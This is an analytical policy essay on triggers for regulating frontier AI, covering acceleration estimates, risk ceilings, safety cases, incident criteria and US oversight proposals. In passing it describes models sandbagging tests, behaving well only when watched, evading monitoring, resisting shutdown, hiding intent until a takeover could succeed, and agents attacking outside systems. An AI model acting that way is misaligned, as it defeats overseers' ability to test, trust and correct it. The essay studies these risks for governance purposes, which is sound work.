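METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips deserve some of the credit. The argument uses a model in which

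software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. If Tadepalli is right, a government could therefore slow recursive self-improvement considerably by restricting the chips that companies use for research. The need for compute matters less for Anthropic's threshold, since 46% is still a substantial part of the gain.

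METR's estimate changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calculated that the estimate implied an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. Before METR's report, even the forecaster among them who expected this soonest had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

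Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

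Anthropic's August risk report shows that an accurate public version can still mislead. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. A company's duties can depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, which is meaningless when estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9.

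### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November Anthropic announced, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's website. In the original filing, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred.

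Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the decision concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had already concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic had a legal reason to be careful about what it told investors, though some of them may have welcomed the news.

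Basing a trigger on expectations makes sense if the trigger is meant to leave time for a response. Test results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects, and Anthropic kept its forecasts, among other material, out of METR's report. If legislators copied the words "observe or expect" into a law, they would also have to give officials the right to see a company's forecasts.

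The threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and detailed logs of all critical AI development, with AI systems searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic must also become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. It had already achieved this for biological weapons in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. An outside expert must review Anthropic's progress. None of these duties requires Anthropic to slow its research.

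### Counting finished tasks

A simpler measure would be the share of research tasks that a company's agents complete without help. If this share rose from a quarter to a half within a year, the average could still hide large differences between kinds of task. The agents might be reliable at monitoring training runs but poor at writing difficult code.

Such a figure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how much faster research is going. If agents instantly did half of all the work and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and experiments still take time. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay the same while the agents got much better. A regulator using this measure as a trigger would need a fixed set of tasks,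 with new ones added as models mastered the old.

OpenAI is working towards an ability that it treats as a danger in its own framework. It said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How capable is too capable?

A government could decide to slow development before models are able to do AI research alone. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the government control when companies may develop AI above a specified level of capability. One ability they wanted to delay was sabotaging AI research and aligning the next model to the AI's own goals. A model might be able to do this before it could replace a company's researchers. They thought the government could impose limits at once, most simply through a complete temporary pause, but might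 skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away. They suggested measuring capability with a combined index, ideally including some private tests that companies can't train their models to pass.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

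The objection applies to bans on traits in general, because abilities such as planning, writing software or helping with AI research come in degrees, and current models have all of them to some extent. Without a test and a threshold, a ban could cover a coding assistant as well as a superintelligence. Supporters could fairly reply that a bill meant to pause advanced AI should affect today's most advanced systems, but that doesn't justify banning ordinary products by accident. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would affect fewer products, but legislators would still have to decide how much of the human work AI must take over before improvement counts as recursive.

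### When tests mislead

A test of a model's abilities works only if the model does its best, and a model that suspects it is being tested might not. Models sometimes voice this suspicion during evaluations. It undermines tests of behaviour most, because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Tests of ability are less affected, since the model would also have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and voicing a suspicion doesn't prove that it is doing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists both hidden abilities and greater awareness of tests among the things it might have underestimated.

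Tests also become too easy. If one model scores 98% and the next 99%, the second may be slightly or vastly more capable. The LessWrong user wunan pointed out that in an Anthropic system card, all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to this point. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out its AI research threshold with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR has the same problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempt METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Once a company can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, it can either assume that the model has crossed it or rely on its own judgement, which is much easier.

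Even a good test can miss what users discover later. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards before they restricted the model in June, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The workaround may have let users reach an ability that the model already had and Anthropic had tried to block. A capability trigger should therefore require new tests after release, as people find better prompts and build better tools. If a model then crosses the threshold, the company can still restrict it if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights.

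## Triggers based on estimated risk, harm and crises

A capability test shows what a model can do, but not how likely it is to hurt anyone. The same model is far less dangerous on an isolated computer than on the open internet with a company's passwords. Governments can instead base triggers on consequences, such as the estimated chance of a disaster, the number of people it would kill, or an accident that has already happened. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that capability is easier to measure than risk but indicates the danger less directly.

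### How much risk other industries accept

Regulators in older industries put numbers on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution unless its cost would far outweigh its benefit.

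Engineers can work with such tiny numbers because they can test the parts. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Millions of flights then show whether the estimate was roughly right. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* adds that in these industries a government agency commonly decides how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they meet the standard, whereas AI companies mostly govern themselves.

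A government could use a risk ceiling indirectly, to set a capability threshold. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to make a deadly pathogen, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The yearly risk is one in 10,000. If officials will tolerate one in 1,000, the trigger should be a model that makes success ten times as likely. Officials would still test the model's abilities, but they could explain the threshold and would know to lower it if more people started trying. Ziosi and colleagues point to several proposals for tying capability thresholds to risk, because current thresholds often ignore factors outside the model, such as how many people are trying to cause harm.

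Many AI developers instead ask how much risk a new model adds compared with a competitor's model or their own previous one, which is a more convenient question. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if this baseline keeps moving, the total risk can rise without anyone noticing. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can more than double after eight releases, even though every release passed.

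### One per cent a month

The AI Futures Project has suggested directly capping the risk that a company may create. Outside assessors with an employee's access would estimate that risk for a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of an existential risk of less than 1% per month.

They derive the figure from the 18-month scenario in the earlier comparison of early and late pauses, in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that a good risk regime could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1% per company per month.

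A company that stays exactly at the ceiling for n months creates a total risk of 1 − 0.99^n. The table also shows a ceiling ten times stricter. Its figures are based on the assumption that each company adds a separate risk.

| Monthly ceiling | Companies at the ceiling | One year | 18 months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 11% | 17% | 30% |
| 1% | 3 | 30% | 42% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
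| 0.1% | 3 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 10% |

Lifland and colleagues call their own risk ceiling "enormously high". Per hour, it is about 14,000 times what aviation allows for a catastrophic failure, and a plane crash doesn't endanger everyone on Earth. It is also more than 1,000 times the yearly risk that British nuclear regulators call unacceptable. They defend the ceiling as what the United States could achieve alone, and say officials could tighten it if China regulated too. But the lowest risk a country can achieve may still be more than its people would accept, and a nuclear plant that could not get below the regulators' limit would not operate.

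A monthly ceiling on each company's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If caution stretched the dangerous period from 18 months to 30, three companies at the ceiling would create a combined risk of 60% instead of 42%. Officials could avoid this by giving each company a fixed risk budget for the whole period.

The danger is also unlikely to be spread evenly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same scenario and assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. On those figures, each of three companies racing at full speed would create an average risk of about 0.8% a month for the first 15 months, so the ceiling would barely slow them. In the last three months, each company's risk would jump to about 11% a month, and they would have to cut it by more than nine-tenths. Lifland and colleagues think late slowdowns are the most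 valuable because more capable AI can help with safety research. This timing could therefore be an advantage, but assessors would have to predict the jump.

### Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Estimates of AI risk usually depend on a chain of judgements. Suppose a takeover requires an AI to develop harmful goals, hide them, get past its monitoring and resist a shutdown. An assessor who gives each step a 50% chance puts the risk of takeover at 6.25%. One who gives each step a 10% chance puts it at 0.01%, which is 625 times lower, although the two assessors differ only fivefold on each step.

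Real forecasters differ about as much. In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most worried quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while the least worried quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities...* uses this result to argue that such numbers are too unreliable for policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and a record of smaller impacts, but neither method works for an AI takeover. A good track record doesn't help much, because a forecaster who never gave any event less than a 1% chance could make around a hundred million predictions before the habit reliably showed up in the scores. The essay also argues that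 governments should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses they can't explain.

This is a strong argument against treating an estimate as a measurement, but a government that rejects every estimate still has to decide whether a company may continue. Assessors who estimate risk over the next few months, using a company's logs and their own tests, also have an easier task than people guessing about 2100. But nobody has shown that assessors could tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

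The way officials combine the estimates could then decide the result. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5%, the average is 1.8%, so the company fails, but the median is 0.5%, so it passes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or permanent disempowerment in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. A few very high estimates can raise an average, so whoever picks the assessors has a great deal of power over the result.

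Agreement among the assessors wouldn't prove them right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90% of AI models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, much closer together than human experts' estimates. But the models learned from much of the same text, which could explain why they agreed.

### How safety cases are meant to help

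A safety case requires the developer to explain its estimate. The method dates from British nuclear regulation in 1965. A developer might begin by claiming that it can use a new model internally for six months without a catastrophe. It would then support this with narrower claims, for example that the model can't copy its own weights to another computer, or that monitors would notice if it tried. It would give evidence for each of these.

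*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that writing out the argument behind a risk assessment helps developers and outsiders find its weaknesses. Assessors who put the risk at 0.01% and at 5% may discover that they disagree mainly about whether the monitoring works. The company could test that by having its staff stage acts of sabotage and counting how many the monitors catch. The test would not resolve every disagreement, particularly about what a more capable model might do, but it is more useful than averaging the two estimates.

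Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the chance of a harm by its severity, which works badly for extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if the severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible chance seems intolerable, and suggests using the British rule requiring practicable precautions instead. That rule gives a company something it can do, but nuclear regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk that no operator may exceed. Without such a limit, a company could take every practicable precaution, still face a 20% chance of disaster, and go ahead.

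Developers may not be able to make a convincing safety case. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* puts their chance of succeeding below 20% if they build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, and considers it unlikely that any of them would hold back alone for lack of such a case. This is one writer's guess, but it suggests that a strict risk ceiling could amount to a ban, and a legislature that adopts such a ceiling should be prepared for every company to fail to meet it.

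### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators can avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying the harm they want to prevent. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

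The two figures are on a similar scale. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when assessing safety rules, so 50 deaths equate to about $650 million. But because the law counts each incident separately, it could miss harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies in separate attacks, they would take $2 billion without any single theft coming near the threshold.

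The figures in SB 53 mostly determine what companies must write about. According to a California Legislature analysis, large developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for doing so. If an incident poses an imminent threat, developers must report it within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days.

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, uses the same figures for a different purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and the government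 would have to convince a court.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) took this to mean that Anthropic thinks an AI model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people at a time. That isn't quite fair, because limiting the power to block a product does not make killing legal, and a developer whose model hurt 40 people could still face lawsuits. But Ackerman has identified a real consequence of the draft, which is that a foreseen risk to 40 people would not be enough to stop a release.

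Lowering the number would do little about the largest dangers, which would exceed any such figure many millions of times over. The word "imminent" matters much more. If a model had a 2% chance of causing a million deaths within three years, the expected toll would be 20,000, yet the government might struggle to show that the danger was imminent. By the time it could, the company might have released the weights.

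*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's best defence is that a power to block products needs clear limits, or officials could use it against a company they dislike. Its own clash with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern, though Anthropic would also benefit commercially from a weaker power. After safety advocates reacted angrily, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

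### Acting on an incident before anyone is hurt

People can agree on an incident more easily than on a forecast, but a rule triggered only by injuries may take effect too late. For example, a developer that discovers a thief has copied its model weights can't see what the thief does next. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose eight criteria meant to catch such cases early. They developed the criteria with Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and tried them on real incidents.

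An official would work through the criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope? Military use, for example, is not.
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take model weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, officials escalate at once, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern?
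5. How severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to cooperate to stop it spreading?
7. Could irreversible harm affect other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger other developers or countries share?

The Hugging Face incident was not reportable under SB 53 because it hurt nobody. Under these criteria, it would probably count as a loss of control and lead to immediate escalation, because agents attacked outside targets without instructions. An official who disagreed with that classification could still issue an alert about a near miss.

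Escalation here means that governments warn each other and coordinate a response, not that they take over a company, so a false alarm would do relatively little harm. However, the criteria depend on information that may be scattered. Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns had left no trace in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists had detected them. Excluding military use would also leave a large gap if governments themselves ran the most capable models.

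### What governments do with a crisis

A serious accident could create political support for measures that governments could not otherwise adopt. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the wealth of private companies leave little hope of a binding global agreement before a crisis. They note that the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety rules and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter requirements for banks.

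They find that governments respond best when the institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. So they recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, preparing ways to shut models down, and defining the conditions that would activate a government's crisis powers. These powers would be subject to democratic accountability.

This is sensible advice, but the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Wilkinson and colleagues study the financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and Covid-19 in detail, and concede that crises "have not reliably produced good governance". They treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a cautionary tale. A frightened government tends to use whatever plan is available, even a bad one, so legislators should also decide in advance when emergency powers expire.

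### Four developments that could move Washington

The Cairo Review expects four developments to push the US government towards direct control. The table lists these predictions separately from reasons that would justify such control.

| Development | Why Washington might take more control | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognised capability threshold | Officials would want a say over its release, especially if its developer called it unsafe | Tests, stronger security and possibly a block on release |
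| Regulators learn too late about a major training run or can't evaluate it | They would lose confidence in voluntary reports | Compulsory reporting and inspection |
| The military comes to depend on frontier models | It would demand guaranteed access and the power to override a company | Reliable supply contracts, but not control for the sake of safety |
| China makes a breakthrough, or a rival builds frontier models into its military | Officials would fear losing the US advantage | Better security, and perhaps negotiations |

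The essay presents Mythos as an early version of the first development. It also describes a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, as contingency planning.

Military dependence and a geopolitical shock are the weakest reasons for public control, even if they turn out to be the most likely causes. They would give the government a motive to speed up AI development and remove restrictions, which could increase the risk of losing control of AI. The best reason to intervene is evidence that a developer can't control its own models, which isn't one of the four.

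### Whether a warning will come first

People who expect a crisis to bring good regulation are relying on one that is bad enough to change minds but small enough to survive. The Hugging Face incident partly supports this view because it did little damage and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. But Gan points out that the White House accord six companies later signed sets no limit on speed, so a survivable warning may still not change enough.

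Warnings may also stop. An AI system that could plan well and expected people to shut it down after a failed attempt would have reason to wait until it was likely to succeed. The incidents people notice would then come mostly from weaker or clumsier systems.

Suppose survivable disasters happen once a year on average and unrecoverable ones once every ten years. The chance that an unrecoverable disaster comes first is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the government needs 18 months to respond after a survivable disaster, the total chance of an unrecoverable one before the response takes effect is about 22%. With a plan that takes a month to carry out, the total falls to about 10%. These figures assume that the danger stays constant, but it would probably grow as models improved. Preparing for a crisis would remove most of the danger that follows a warning, but only measures already in force could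 reduce the 9% chance that an unrecoverable disaster comes without warning.

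## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

A threshold has no effect until someone who has seen the evidence decides that a model has crossed it, and someone with authority acts on that decision. These are often different people. An outside evaluator may know a model well but have no power to stop it, and the cabinet secretary who does may never have seen its test results.

In 2026, officials, legislators and companies in the United States divided the work in very different ways. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to let the government test their models early. On the same day, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for compulsory tests by an agency that could not block a release. On 10 June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which would let the government block or reverse a release. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte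 and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress.

| | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | On what proof | How a stop ends |
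|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | The NSA, if the developer volunteers | Nobody | None, because there is no stop | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, the government's AI testing body, before public release | Only the developer | CAISI recommends, the developer decides | The developer decides |
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, perhaps later the government | An agency, possibly only through a court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | The developer corrects the problem, or a court declines to uphold a provisional stop |
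| FRONTIER Act | A private verifier with a government licence | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | After 45 or 90 days, or sooner if the developer meets the stated conditions |
| White House Accord | The company's own staff and an outside auditor | Only the company | No stated standard | The company decides |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A private evaluator that certifies itself | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | By decision of the court |

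### Who examines the model

The NSA is a sensible judge of cyber capability, since it knows classified attack techniques that a private evaluator has never seen. But the order assigns it no other testing. The agency was also reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks, so it may value the abilities whose risks it is supposed to judge.

OpenAI would give the job to CAISI, with help from the security agencies and access to classified computers. CAISI would test the most capable models before public release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This prevents a slow agency from blocking products, but it also means companies benefit if the agency stays small. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) points out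 that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up with them.

Suppose a thorough evaluation takes one team 30 days, and five companies each release a new model every two months. CAISI would have to complete 30 evaluations a year, but with one team it could complete only 12, and the other 18 models would go on sale unexamined. Congress could keep the deadline but make an exception for any model that had already failed part of the evaluation.

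The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private verifiers, which would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This is a clever incentive, because a verifier that ignored a problem to please a client would be risking its business. It would risk little else, however, because the bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

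Only "very large" developers would need a verifier, meaning companies that over the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money but had little revenue would not need one, however capable its models were.

Anthropic's draft bill also requires outside evaluators, but they would certify themselves, and Hashim notes that the bill sets no standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Letting companies choose among evaluators would cause a problem even if the evaluators were honest. Suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If a company can try three and publish the most favourable report,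 the chance that at least one clears the model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Anthropic had warned of this "evaluator shopping" in its June framework, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, especially when the stakes were high. The draft bill's weaker rule would let audits begin quickly, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days just to write the licensing regulations. But a law could be just as quick if it started with self-certified evaluators and required licences a year later. According to Hashim, the draft never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators.

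Khan suggests the simpler option of having a government team examine the labs. There are only about five frontier labs, so the team might be able to work faster and more independently than a private industry that doesn't exist yet. This seems right if Congress will pay for the team. A few dozen expert examiners would cost far less than the models they examine, and they would not need to win their next contract from a company they had just criticised.

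### Who can stop it

Under the White House Accord, each company would have to stop itself. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), they agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

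An outside auditor is better than none, and directors who receive a bad report in writing can't easily claim they didn't know. But nobody outside the company can act on the report. The weakness was visible on the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start".

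OpenAI's blueprint would give the public more information but leave the decision with the developer. OpenAI argues that CAISI should first build up its expertise and credibility, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Publication would put some pressure on a company, since customers might avoid a model that the government advised against and injured people could cite the advice in court. OpenAI also says that developers should remain liable for severe harms, although Khan notes that OpenAI states this only as a principle and leaves legislators to make it work. An evaluator that can't block a model suits OpenAI commercially, but it would be least useful against a reckless company, which is the most likely to ignore advice.

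Anthropic's June framework goes further. Amodei compares the system he wants with the US Federal Aviation Administration, which won't let an airliner carry passengers until the plane has passed its tests. An agency could fine developers, ban them from releasing more models until they corrected violations, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The framework offers legislators several optional safeguards against political abuse, one of which would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only if an evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect companies from officials with a grudge, but it would also prevent officials with strong evidence of danger from acting if a competent evaluator disagreed.

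The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce much more freedom. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a verifier's report. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule the advice. This allows fast decisions, but it puts great trust in one political appointee.

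The Act also has a serious gap, because an emergency order could cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has written that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so closing the gap would take another act of Congress.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to bring its own detailed case to a federal court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. Courts are harder to bully than officials, and they can act within days when they have to. But few judges have experience evaluating frontier models, and under the draft they would give no special weight to the views of people who do. Hashim quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who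 thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

Who decides also depends on more than formal powers. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that the June order and officials' public statements should have made Anthropic feel free to release Fable without explicit approval, because the voluntary testing programme didn't exist yet. But the company was in a bitter dispute with the Department of War, so common sense suggested getting approval first. The government restricted the model that same month. A company in this position can't know whose approval it needs, so it too has good reason to want the power written down.

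### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator can read the logs, sit in on discussions and ask a researcher why an experiment was dropped from the final report, while an evaluator who visits for a week sees what the company has prepared. Because METR had seen the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it could tell that the public version understated the pace of the company's research.

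The proposals differ in how much access they would give evaluators. Anthropic's framework would give an evaluator the unredacted risk report, the company's most capable models and "reasonable responses to relevant questions", but the evaluator would still have to know which questions to ask. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier see unredacted materials and records at any time, which is closer to embedding. The draft SAFE AI Act would fully embed government evaluators.

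Companies have good reason to hesitate over giving evaluators access, because someone who works at OpenAI in spring and at Anthropic in autumn could carry valuable secrets from one to the other, even unintentionally. Anthropic would therefore forbid evaluators to copy or disclose confidential information, but otherwise leave them free to publish, including complaints about how the company had treated them. Limits on publication matter as much as access, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this by giving an official the power to see the full report.

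Karpf's objection about pay is easier to answer with a law than with a voluntary arrangement. Suppose five companies each host five evaluators, and each evaluator earns $400,000 a year, about what Karpf says Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs. The total would be $10 million a year, or 0.01% of the companies' revenue if together they earned $100 billion. An agency could collect that share as a levy and assign the evaluators, so that no company paid its own evaluators. Anthropic's framework mentions a common industry fund and a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job at an AI company.

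Even a well-paid evaluator may lose independence after a year among friendly colleagues, by coming to see things their way. Regular rotation would help, but evaluators would leave just as they had learned how the company worked. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the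 problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may have shared something OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect, and letting evaluators in doesn't mean staff may tell them everything. But the case shows that employees who work with an evaluator can disagree with their employer about what they may tell it, and that the employer decides. An engineer who later notices something alarming in a log may conclude that mentioning it isn't worth the risk.

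The companies' proposals leave this gap open. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report concerns to company leaders, regulators or "other appropriate authorities", and Anthropic's would protect reports to the government or "other appropriate recipients". It is unclear whether a nonprofit such as METR would count. A law could name accredited evaluators as appropriate recipients, require each company to write down what staff may share with them, and send disputes to the regulator before anyone is fired.

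### How much proof a stop needs

Suppose 5% of new frontier models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. So only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, are dangerous.

American civil courts usually require proof that a claim is "more likely than not" true, which means a chance above 50%. If the government had to meet that standard to show that the model was dangerous, it would lose, even though the test is fairly good. But a 32% chance of danger can still be too high to accept, just as few people would board a plane with that chance of a serious fault.

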